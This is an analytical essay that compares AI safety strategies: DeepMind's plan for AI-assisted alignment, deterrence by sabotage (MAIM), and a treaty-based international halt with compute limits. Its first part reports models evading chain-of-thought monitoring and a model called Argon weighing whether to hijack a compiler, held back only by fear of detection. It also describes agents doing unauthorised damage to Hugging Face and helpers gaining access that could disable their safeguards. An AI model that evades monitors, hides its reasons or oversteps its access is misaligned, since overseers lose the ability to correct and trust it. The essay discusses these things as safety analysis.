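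Amplified oversight is meant to help people judge an AI system's output. One obstacle is that a dishonest AI system can break an easy question into so many hard ones that its opponent can't find the flaw. Shah and Farquhar's team has published a form of debate that partly solves this by having the opponent estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The dishonest system must then say which estimate is wrong, but its own argument is too confusing for it to do so. This is a theoretical result, and the team hasn't yet published most of its experiments on debate. In another study, evidence gathered by AI helped people check facts, but also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and become less accurate.

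People can also read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. A model may leave out its real reasons on easy tasks, but the team's experiments suggest that it struggles to do so on tasks it can't complete without writing out its reasoning. Similarly, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

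He also quotes a passage in which Argon decides not to hijack a compiler because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Being able to read this is useful, but Argon's reason isn't reassuring, since it would no longer apply if Argon thought nobody would find out. Google's researchers expect to fall back on AI control if models stop reasoning in readable text, and control is the line of defence that doesn't support bootstrapping.

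Not everyone agrees that a trustworthy helper is essential. *What's the short timeline plan* lists, among the things "we need to achieve", that the first AI to significantly speed up alignment research isn't successfully scheming. One response quotes this as an example of an "unwarranted amount of doom mentality". The objection has some force where people can check the work, because results that hold up are useful even if the AI is scheming, but much less for research that nobody can verify.

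### Computing power for alignment

Even a trustworthy helper won't advance alignment if Google gives it other work. One of Dickens's conditions is therefore that Google devote enough computing power to alignment for it to advance faster than capabilities, although improving its next model might be more profitable. RAND's method tended to leave out conditions like this one, which concern the planner's own conduct.

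Shah and colleagues write that if automation favours capabilities research, more investment in automated safety research may be necessary, but they leave how to do this to future work. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (2026), Dickens estimates that capabilities research receives about 100 times as much investment as alignment. The estimate isn't specific to Google, and alignment may not need equal funding, but it suggests that current incentives strongly favour capabilities research.

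Speeding up both kinds of research equally wouldn't correct this. If AI made both ten times faster, the ratio would stay the same, but the time between generations of models would fall from, say, ten months to one. Any safety work that can't go faster, such as observing how people use a model over several months, would no longer fit between generations.

Google's decision to withhold Argon shows that it will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. Delaying one release is a much smaller sacrifice than giving a large share of its computers to alignment work while rivals use theirs to get ahead. The most likely failure is that managers postpone the alignment work a little at each launch without ever deciding to abandon it.

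The condition is necessary for aligned superintelligence, but Google needn't supply all the computing power. Governments or other companies could pay for the research and publish the results. Google could keep the same alignment budget and slow its capabilities research instead. The condition would be better worded as "someone does enough alignment research before Google builds a model that needs it."

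### Useful but not a threat

The next condition, which is helpful but not necessary, is that an AI capable of solving alignment isn't itself an existential threat. Even if such an AI could destroy humanity, the plan could still work if developers had aligned it, because it wouldn't try, or if their safeguards contained it.

Treating it as necessary would make the plan look much weaker than it is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the helper is aligned and, if it isn't, a 70% chance that it is too weak or too well contained to cause a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by the helper is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%. Requiring both conditions would give 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The chance that bootstrapping succeeds could be lower than 88%, because a helper that is merely contained may do no useful research.

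A capable AI helper is likely to be dangerous if it is misaligned. If it understands how developers train and monitor models, it has much of the knowledge it would need to evade them. Google recommends its highest level of security for a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, because unrestricted access to such a model could be catastrophic. Shah and colleagues warn that developers may soon be unable to argue that a model is too weak to cause severe harm. Agents have already done unauthorised damage during a test, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

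A helper doesn't need every ability or permission at once. It can write code for experiments without being able to change the systems that monitor it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is usually quick to see danger, doesn't think Argon is capable enough to justify the most serious alarm. The most likely failure is that researchers gradually give the helper more access because it saves time, until it has enough to disable the safeguards meant to contain it.

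### A problem the helper can solve

Dickens's last condition is that a strong but not superintelligent AI can in principle solve alignment. If this is false, bootstrapping can't lead to aligned superintelligence. The paper's narrower goal could still be met, as long as nobody builds a superintelligence before someone finds another solution.

He worries that people may need to make moral progress before they can specify how an AI should behave, and that unaligned systems may be unable to help make it. His example is the mere addition paradox, a puzzle about the value of adding people to a population. Most people accept its premises but reject the conclusion that follows from them. An AI that learned its ethics from people might inherit this contradiction.

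Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, so a model can be aligned in their sense without resolving any moral paradox. This definition makes the technical problem easier, but a superintelligence that faithfully carried out mistaken or selfish intentions could still do enormous damage.

The first helper also doesn't have to solve the whole problem, because in bootstrapping each generation only has to align a somewhat more capable successor. A commenter on *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* describes this as the probability P(x, y, t) that people and trusted AI systems at capability level x can align systems at level y given time t. Smaller steps and more time should make each handover safer, but smaller steps also mean more handovers.

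If each handover has a 95% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, ten in a row have about a 60% chance of all succeeding, and twenty have about 36%. If the chance of failure instead starts at 5% and halves with each handover, the whole series has about a 90% chance of success, however long it is. Bootstrapping therefore works over many generations only if aligned systems get better at alignment faster than the problem gets harder. The commenter is pessimistic about this because the chances are hard to raise and easy to lower, for instance by building models whose reasoning people can't read.

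There is almost no direct evidence either way, because nobody has completed a handover to a system that people couldn't check themselves. Shah and colleagues think an overseer can probably manage a moderately more capable system, but not a superintelligence. The most likely failure is that small errors pass from one generation to the next until no system in the chain can or will correct them.

### What the list leaves out

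Dickens says the plan depends on many more conditions. One of the most important is that other companies adopt similar safeguards. Shah and colleagues call governance at least as important, because an attacker who can't misuse Google's model can switch to a less secure one.

Other companies' behaviour can also affect Google's standards. When Google judges whether a model's risk is acceptable, it may consider whether a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If so, Google's model adds less danger, and Google may decide it can release it with less protection. This reasoning is sound for each release, but if every company follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

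Several of the eight conditions could also fail for the same reason. A model that hides its abilities and intentions can defeat the tests, make its research impossible to trust and look safe enough to be given more access, so multiplying eight separate probabilities would misestimate the plan's chance of success.

| Condition | Necessary or helpful? | Main failure mode | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
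| Predictable progress | Necessary that no jump is both large and general; otherwise helpful | A company suddenly puts far more computing power or research into a model | Fairly good: broad measures rise steadily, though single tests jump |
| Time to respond | Helpful if Google will pause release and internal use; otherwise necessary | Google relies on a model internally before the safeguards are ready | Mixed: Google withheld Argon, but its safeguards were behind |
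| Knowing which capabilities are dangerous | Necessary only that thresholds aren't too high | Harm comes by a route nobody foresaw | Weak: thresholds rest largely on Google's own judgement |
| Tests that reveal the danger | Necessary for preventing misuse; has a fallback for AI research | Users get more out of a model than the testers did | Mixed, and harder to interpret as models recognise tests |
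| A helper that people can trust or check | At least one of three routes is necessary for bootstrapping | Its research looks sound but isn't, and nobody can tell | Weak: readable reasoning helps for now, but oversight methods are unproven |
| Computing power for alignment | Necessary for aligned superintelligence, but others could supply it | Google keeps putting more profitable work first | Very little that is specific to Google |
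| A helper that is useful but not a threat | Helpful, because alignment or containment can replace it | Researchers gradually give it too much access | Mixed: current models can do damage but don't seem able to cause a catastrophe |
| A problem the helper can solve | Necessary for aligned superintelligence, not for the paper's own goal | Errors accumulate from one generation to the next | Almost none |

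## Seven conditions for deterring a race to superintelligence

Dickens found the conditions for Google DeepMind's plan by reading it and asking what it needs. When scholars have studied a type of strategy for decades, as they have deterrence, an analyst can start from their theory of how such strategies succeed. In deterrence, one party, the deterrer, tries to dissuade another from an action by threatening to make that party worse off if it goes ahead.

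### A threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that deterrence could restrain a race to superintelligence. A state with the only superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, and a state that lost control of one might destroy them along with itself. Either outcome would endanger rivals, so the three expect them to sabotage a threatening project before it succeeds. If every state expects this sabotage, none has much reason to start such a project. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The threatened attacks form an escalation ladder, from covert interference with a project, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, to wider hostilities.

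The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the balance in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. The timing is different, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a nuclear power would have to gain before striking first made sense:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the victim, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of the attempt. If π is 10%, D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to be worth 910. Without retaliation, it would have to be worth only 10. The paper assumes that the loser of a race to artificial general intelligence couldn't retaliate, because the winner would dominate it completely. Even if that is exaggerated, states can't count on punishing the winner afterwards. MAIM therefore has to work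 before the race is over, and rivals must recognize the danger before then.

### The checklist

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis uses deterrence theory to list seven conditions for deterring a race to superintelligence. He illustrates his terms with the American effort to deter China from invading Taiwan. One of these terms is "red line", the point that triggers the deterrer's response.

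| Condition | Deterring an invasion of Taiwan | Deterring a race to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The unwanted act has to cross the red line | An invasion can't begin without an attack | No state can reach superintelligence without doing what its rivals have forbidden |
| The deterrer can monitor the line | A large attack is easy to see | Rivals can tell when a project has gone too far |
| The deterrer can communicate the line clearly | American policy is deliberately ambiguous, but China knows that an attack might bring a response | Both governments know what would provoke sabotage |
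| The deterrer's capability is credible | China believes the United States could intervene or do severe economic damage | Each state believes the other could stop its project |
| The deterrer's will is credible | China believes the United States would accept the cost of responding | Each state believes the other would risk retaliation |
| The cost outweighs the gain | China would lose more than Taiwan is worth to it | Sabotage would cost a state more than it could hope to win |
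| The deterred state responds to costs and benefits | Chinese leaders weigh the consequences | Leaders of both states weigh the consequences |

Abecassis concludes that MAIM is unlikely to be effective or stable, mainly because of its red lines. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply to Abecassis and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven features of nuclear deterrence and find that it clearly lacks four, including certainty about who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM threatens to disable a project, not to retaliate, so the risk of sabotage can deter a state that doesn't know who would be responsible. That is a good answer on attribution, but it doesn't address unclear lines or poor visibility, which matter for both kinds of threat. Abecassis's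 list is harder to dismiss because it covers deterrence in general, not just nuclear deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with him about the outcome. They say MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, and they hope it will hold off the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can build a system they can verify. Several of the seven conditions are helpful but not necessary for that more modest aim.

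### Drawing a line that rivals can see

Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Abecassis thinks this is close to the last point at which anyone could respond, because a state might need very little time to turn automated research into a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They say Abecassis argues that it could take only days or weeks, but he only notes that others find that speed plausible. His objection that the margin for error is small also applies to a recursion that takes several months.

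A state could also pursue dominance without crossing the line. Hendrycks and Khoja define a recursion as fully autonomous research, so a company could have a few people approve its AI systems' proposals and claim it had never started one. Abecassis calls this kind of gradual approach "salami slicing". Hendrycks and Khoja consider a recursion the most plausible route to dominance, but the checklist requires that there be no way to reach dominance without crossing the line.

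Moving the line earlier would make it harder to avoid, but it would also forbid more work. A model built to be the best at programming will probably be better at AI research too, and its developers can extend its abilities after training, so a line around dangerous skills would have to cover most work on frontier models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to keep the benefits of safe AI progress, which would be difficult if most of that progress were grounds for sabotage.

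Any line is useless if rivals can't tell when someone crosses it. Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to expect them to struggle in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). First, chips, computing power and data centres are relatively easy to track, but better algorithms, which are harder to track, can matter as much. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than American companies spend on theirs. Progress may also be too fast for intelligence services to follow, and they would have to watch many laboratories at once. Finally, spying is itself provocative, because an agent who can see how far a rival has got can often steal the work.

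Arnold worries about false alarms as well as missed breakthroughs. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. The risk of such a mistake accumulates over time. Suppose each country has a 2% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other is about to win, with each chance independent of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so within five years is 1 − 0.98^120, or about 91%. A false alarm needn't lead to an attack. Both countries could also demand stronger evidence, but they would then be more likely to miss a real breakthrough. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

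Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could start a war, but they blame the race itself, since rivals would be just as afraid and know just as little about each other without MAIM. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that anyone can monitor whether a rival crosses the line.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis objects that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to respond when a rival crosses a certain line unless it can tell when that happens. If it needs inspectors to tell, it needs the inspections before it can make the threat meant to obtain them. The only way out he sees is to threaten things that aren't clearly connected with dangerous AI until the rival admits inspectors. He thinks this would be unprecedented and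 that states would resist it as blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with the espionage and sabotage that states can already carry out, and add verification later. That breaks the circle if spies alone can learn enough to justify the first threat. The condition to investigate is therefore that intelligence services can recognise a dangerous project early enough to act, before any inspections, which is narrower than "the line can be monitored". Arnold's four problems are all reasons to doubt this. A threat based on something visible from a distance, such as the size of a data centre, would be easier to start with, but it would also apply to harmless projects.

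On clear communication, Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone, but the example at least shows that they can hold back even when the line is vague. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a threshold like "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone. So deterrence requires some shared idea of what would provoke a response, and a precise line is helpful but not necessary.

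They add that if verbal warnings fail, the first acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far. This conflicts with their point that sabotage needn't be attributable. An anonymous attack can delay a project, but if a training run fails for no obvious reason, its developers may conclude that they have a bug, not that a foreign government objects.

### A threat that a state could and would carry out

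Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to disrupt. The largest data centres are hard to hide or put underground, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Abecassis replies that developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model and that their hardware is spread over many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that each country would need nuclear weapons to hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland.

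In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotage each other's projects, which slows both but has never halted AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and the players' assumptions partly determine the results. Still, the results fit the rest of the evidence on both sides, which suggests that sabotage could cause substantial delays but gives little reason to think it could permanently stop a determined state.

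MAIM needs states to leave their own AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead proposes that the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure while both countries promise not to attack each other's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry. A government that successfully followed this advice would make the threat of sabotage less credible.

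The conflict extends to the companies' own safety plans. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that supporters of MAIM might not want laboratories to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals could then neither see their work nor disrupt it without using force. But Google DeepMind's plan relies on strong security to keep thieves from misusing its models. Pursuing both strategies would require security that keeps out criminals but not rival governments, which is difficult to maintain.

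Deterrence also requires a rival to believe that a state would carry out its threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the rival could deter the sabotage in turn. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over apparently harmless research, particularly while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, because the United States has risked nuclear war before, in the Cuban missile crisis.

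Hendrycks and Khoja answer that security services already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. They also expect ideas about acceptable behaviour to change, as happened with nuclear weapons. Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. These points make covert action plausible, but an agency that prepares an attack still needs a leader who will order it.

Capability and will also have to be credible for the same attack. States would probably be willing to use covert interference, but it may achieve only a delay. Large physical attacks might do more, but it is much harder to imagine a government ordering them against a nuclear power. When the two conditions are listed separately, each can look true because of a different attack, even though no single attack satisfies both. A better wording would be "there is at least one attack that the state could carry out, would carry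 out, and expects to delay the project long enough to matter".

More credibility isn't always safer. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of states in simulated nuclear crises. The pairing with the highest mutual credibility, two copies of Claude, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, among the fastest in the tournament. Each side believed the other's threats and escalated anyway. This is weak evidence about how real leaders would behave, but it shows that mutual credibility doesn't guarantee restraint.

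### What a state stands to gain

The last two conditions concern the deterred state's decision. Suppose it compares racing with holding back. Let G be what it gains if its project succeeds, C what it loses if sabotage stops the project, and s the chance that sabotage does so. On average, holding back is better only if:

s > G / (G + C)

Sabotage has to work more than half the time if the gain and the loss are equal, and more than 91% of the time if the gain is ten times the loss. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe the prize as lasting dominance and the alternative as possible subjugation or destruction, so by their account the gain is enormous. Abecassis therefore doubts that the threat of delay is enough to deter a race.

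The loss may also be small. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that halts its own programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged. If the sabotaged state loses nothing more, C is zero and a state loses nothing by trying, however often sabotage works. To raise C, a rival could threaten things other than the project. Deterrence theorists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which makes the unwanted act likely to fail. Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which brings a much greater risk of war.

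Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing has drawbacks for a state even if no one disrupts it. The state has to spend resources on protection that it could have spent on research, and by refusing to negotiate it shows its rivals that its intentions are hostile. They argue that no state that expected such a strong response would pursue dominance whatever the consequences. Abecassis concedes that leaders often turn down gambles that look good on average, which would make them easier to deter than the formula implies. But he adds that fear can have the opposite effect, because a state that expects to be dominated if it holds back has more to gain by racing.

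Public statements suggest that some leaders think the gain is very large. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They see less sign of this in China, which doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and in some fields long before others, so that no single step gives a state complete dominance. If he is right, G is smaller and states are easier to deter. But they would also have less reason to threaten sabotage, and it would be harder to say which of many small steps should trigger sabotage.

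### Three claims and two conclusions

Delaney takes a different approach from Abecassis and turns MAIM into an argument with three claims, using the case in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China takes action against American AI development (about 60%).
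3. If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

The percentages are his own, and they multiply to about 25%. He distinguishes two conclusions that he thinks critics have confused. Descriptive MAIM is the prediction that threats or attacks will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the view that a slow, joint path under continued threat of sabotage is the safest likely to be available, so people should try to bring it about. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang defend both. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they expect MAIM to become the default.

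Delaney's 25% estimate depends heavily on how he defines success. He counts the second claim as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, then describes the 25% as the chance of a delay of at least six months. But the first two claims already guarantee that delay, and their joint probability is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so by his own figures the delay is more likely than he says. The third claim is needed only for the stronger outcome in which the United States backs down. His definition also leaves out the best case for deterrence, in which the United States believes the threat and China never has to attack.

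His first claim could fail if AI advances too quickly for China to notice the danger in time. It could also fail if progress is slow enough for China to keep up or steal the latest models, because the United States would then never get far enough ahead to threaten it. MAIM is most plausible between these extremes, when a leader takes months or years to gain a decisive advantage.

Someone can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation. Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM leads to nuclear war, MAIM leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead. A person who thinks alignment is almost impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, but someone who expects alignment to be manageable, or who fears nuclear winter more than misaligned AI, would not. The seven conditions can't settle this disagreement because they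 concern only whether deterrence works.

### Accidents, companies and other states

The checklist describes one deterrer and one deterred state, each able to carry out its decisions. A race to superintelligence is unlikely to be that simple, and several further conditions pass the negation test.

One condition is that a state can tell sabotage from an accident. OpenAI's agents, not anyone in the American government, attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If agents like these had broken into a Chinese AI company, Beijing could easily have taken it for deliberate sabotage and responded in kind. Wildeford and Delaney also warn that AI could imitate another country's methods, which would make it hard to know whom to blame. The new hotline between the United States and China could help if each believes what the other says on it.

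Another condition is that a government can control its companies. Threatening Washington achieves nothing if Washington doesn't know what a laboratory is doing, or won't order it to stop. Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker, which he thinks fits China better than the United States. He expects the American government to take more control if China starts attacking. Abecassis adds that a government may let companies continue because it fears that intervening would ruin its only chance of winning. China could then face a government that cares about the harms and benefits of continuing but has left the decision to people who don't bear most of them.

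Abecassis's analysis leaves out third states, which complicate deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Another state able to deter the leader makes a race more dangerous for the leader, which could strengthen deterrence. But that state's government could also misread the evidence, and an agreement between the United States and China wouldn't bind it.

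A state must also believe that it will be safe if it holds back. Otherwise it has little reason to comply, because its rivals might overtake it or attack it anyway. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this with a game in which one state signals that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage to violate another's sovereignty, and the other then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. Such a signal is hard to make believable because, as Delaney observes, the usual international pressures would no longer constrain a state with such an advantage. He suggests that the United States could train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build replacements without that rule, but he doubts that it would restrict itself so much.

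### Delay instead of prevention

Sabotage might slow a race even if it can't stop it. Suppose attacks cut both countries' rate of progress by a third. Work that would have taken two years would then take three, and the extra year is roughly what Amodei hopes to gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also think deterrence could slow AI progress, but they find a permanent halt implausible. They consider slowing both sides an advantage over a race, in which each country tries to slow only the other.

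This weaker outcome requires neither a precise line nor near-certain success. A state only needs to detect some dangerous projects and disrupt them often enough. But companies under attack may not use an extra year for cautious research. They would become more secretive and might refuse outside evaluators for fear of spies. Sabotage could also damage safety research, which uses the same computers as the targeted projects, and managers who had lost months to an attack might cut tests to make up the time.

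The delays would probably shrink too, as developers learned to protect themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better surveillance and cybersecurity could eventually make covert sabotage impossible. Rivals would then have to threaten missile attacks or give up deterrence, and deterrence by missiles alone would be dangerously unstable. Partial deterrence is therefore most useful as a temporary measure, if governments use the delay to reach a verifiable agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly present MAIM as a route to enforceable agreements that states would otherwise have little reason to accept.

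Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the factories that make advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Both are easier to watch than the work of an AI laboratory, and a rival could respond long before anyone had a decisive weapon. An earlier line would improve the weakest conditions on his checklist, but states would have to delay some of the benefits of AI. They would also be using deterrence to prevent the development of advanced AI altogether, not just the final race to superintelligence.

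## An international halt compared with rival strategies

A list of conditions can show that a strategy is weak, but governments also need to know whether the alternatives are weaker. To compare strategies, an analyst judges them by the same outcome, lists the conditions each one needs, estimates the chance that all of those conditions hold, and asks what happens if any fail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) does much of this for four possible futures, though without probabilities. Barnett and Scher, who both work on MIRI's technical governance team, favour an international halt.

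### Four scenarios and four risks

In the Light-Touch scenario, private companies keep developing AI much as they do now, with little government involvement. Barnett and Scher describe three ways this could end well. American companies could gain a decisive advantage and use it to control AI elsewhere, defensive technology could protect everyone from other people's AI, or the United States and China could monitor each other while both continue developing AI. They think these outcomes depend on alignment being fairly easy and on defences keeping up with new weapons. They are most doubtful that defences can keep up with biological weapons, which seem much easier to make than to defend against.

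In the US National Project, the American government takes charge of AI development, races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI worldwide. Barnett and Scher list seven failure modes, any of which would defeat the project. Turned round, they are seven necessary conditions:

- The United States keeps its lead.
- Dangerous capabilities don't spread to terrorists or hostile states.
- Rivals don't stop the project by war or sabotage.
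- Hardware and software allow AI to advance that far.
- The resulting AI is aligned.
- It gives the United States a decisive advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
- The people in charge neither seize power for themselves nor shrink from using the advantage.

Threat of Sabotage is a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It requires states to detect and disrupt a dangerous project before a rival completes it. Barnett and Scher add that even if the two powers stopped fearing each other, they might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

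In Off Switch and Halt, countries first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere. They then use it to halt that work, perhaps for decades. The halt could start as an emergency response to a dangerous system, continue as a pause of months or years, and become a long moratorium once governments had set up inspections.

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario by four risks. One is lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

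| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

They prefer the halt because they expect superintelligence built soon to escape human control, and they think alignment may take decades, which no other scenario provides. A reader who expects alignment to be easy would lower the ratings in the first column and might choose a different strategy. Their case for building the off switch extends beyond the halt, because the ability to find and shut down an AI project would also help against terrorists and would be needed if a National Project became too dangerous.

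The table compares unlike things, however. The National Project's high ratings reflect the ways it could fail, whereas the halt's low ratings describe a world in which the halt already exists. The difficulty of achieving a halt appears only in a separate list of drawbacks, even though governments that attempt one may fail.

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 50% on the present course and 10% under a working halt, and that an attempt to set up a halt has a 20% chance of success. If a failed attempt leaves the risk at 50%, the overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50%, or 42%. If a failed attempt instead drives AI work into secret military projects and raises the risk to 60%, the overall risk is 50%, the same as with no attempt. An analyst therefore has to estimate both the chance that a halt's conditions hold and the harm done if they don't.

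### A draft treaty and its conditions

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the halt as a draft treaty. Like an earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), it borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The 2025 draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, slightly fewer than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model that was near the frontier in 2025. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. Owners would also have to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips and keep it where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this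 rule would affect few individuals. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement, and either country could veto its decisions.

For the halt to work, seven conditions have to hold:

1. The major powers agree to it.
2. Inspectors can count and monitor the computing power that matters.
3. Someone finds violations before they produce a dangerous system.
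4. The threat of enforcement is credible.
5. Better algorithms and smaller clusters don't undo the limit.
6. The halt lasts long enough.
7. There is a safe way out of it.

### Would the major powers agree?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The two countries therefore need to agree from the start, and the rest of the world needs to join later. The draft agreement gives other countries a reason to join, since only members could buy AI chips freely.

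Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. There has been some movement since then. The heads of rival companies backed Amodei's September 2026 proposal, and a voluntary White House accord followed. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that after a summit the same month, the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

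In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This exchange would help prepare for a treaty, because inspectors from both countries would need to agree on what makes a model dangerous.

But none of this commits anyone to a halt. Amodei asked for a slowdown, which is much less than a halt lasting decades, and Trump rejected even that. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that before the summit he opposed new rules that might slow AI, though he said the authorities could step in when necessary. The White House document also did not specify which incidents the new channel would cover or who would run it.

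Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect little more. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. America doesn't want to give up its lead in AI, and China, which is close enough to believe it can catch up, doesn't want to be locked in behind.

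The evidence from 2026 therefore makes talks look more likely than a year earlier, but a halt still looks unlikely without another shock. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. They may, but leaders who accept that superintelligence is dangerous may also conclude that they must build it before a rival does.

### Counting the chips

Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring is practical because advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips and few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. China's growing chip industry makes this harder, and inspectors would still have to find the chips that companies have already sold.

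A small hidden cluster might not matter much, depending on how quickly a cluster of that size could break the limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 calculations. The table extends this estimate to larger clusters, assuming they are equally efficient.

| H100s in the cluster | How easy it is to find | Time to reach the limit | Time to reach 100 times the limit |
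|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Probably hard | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Probably hard | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

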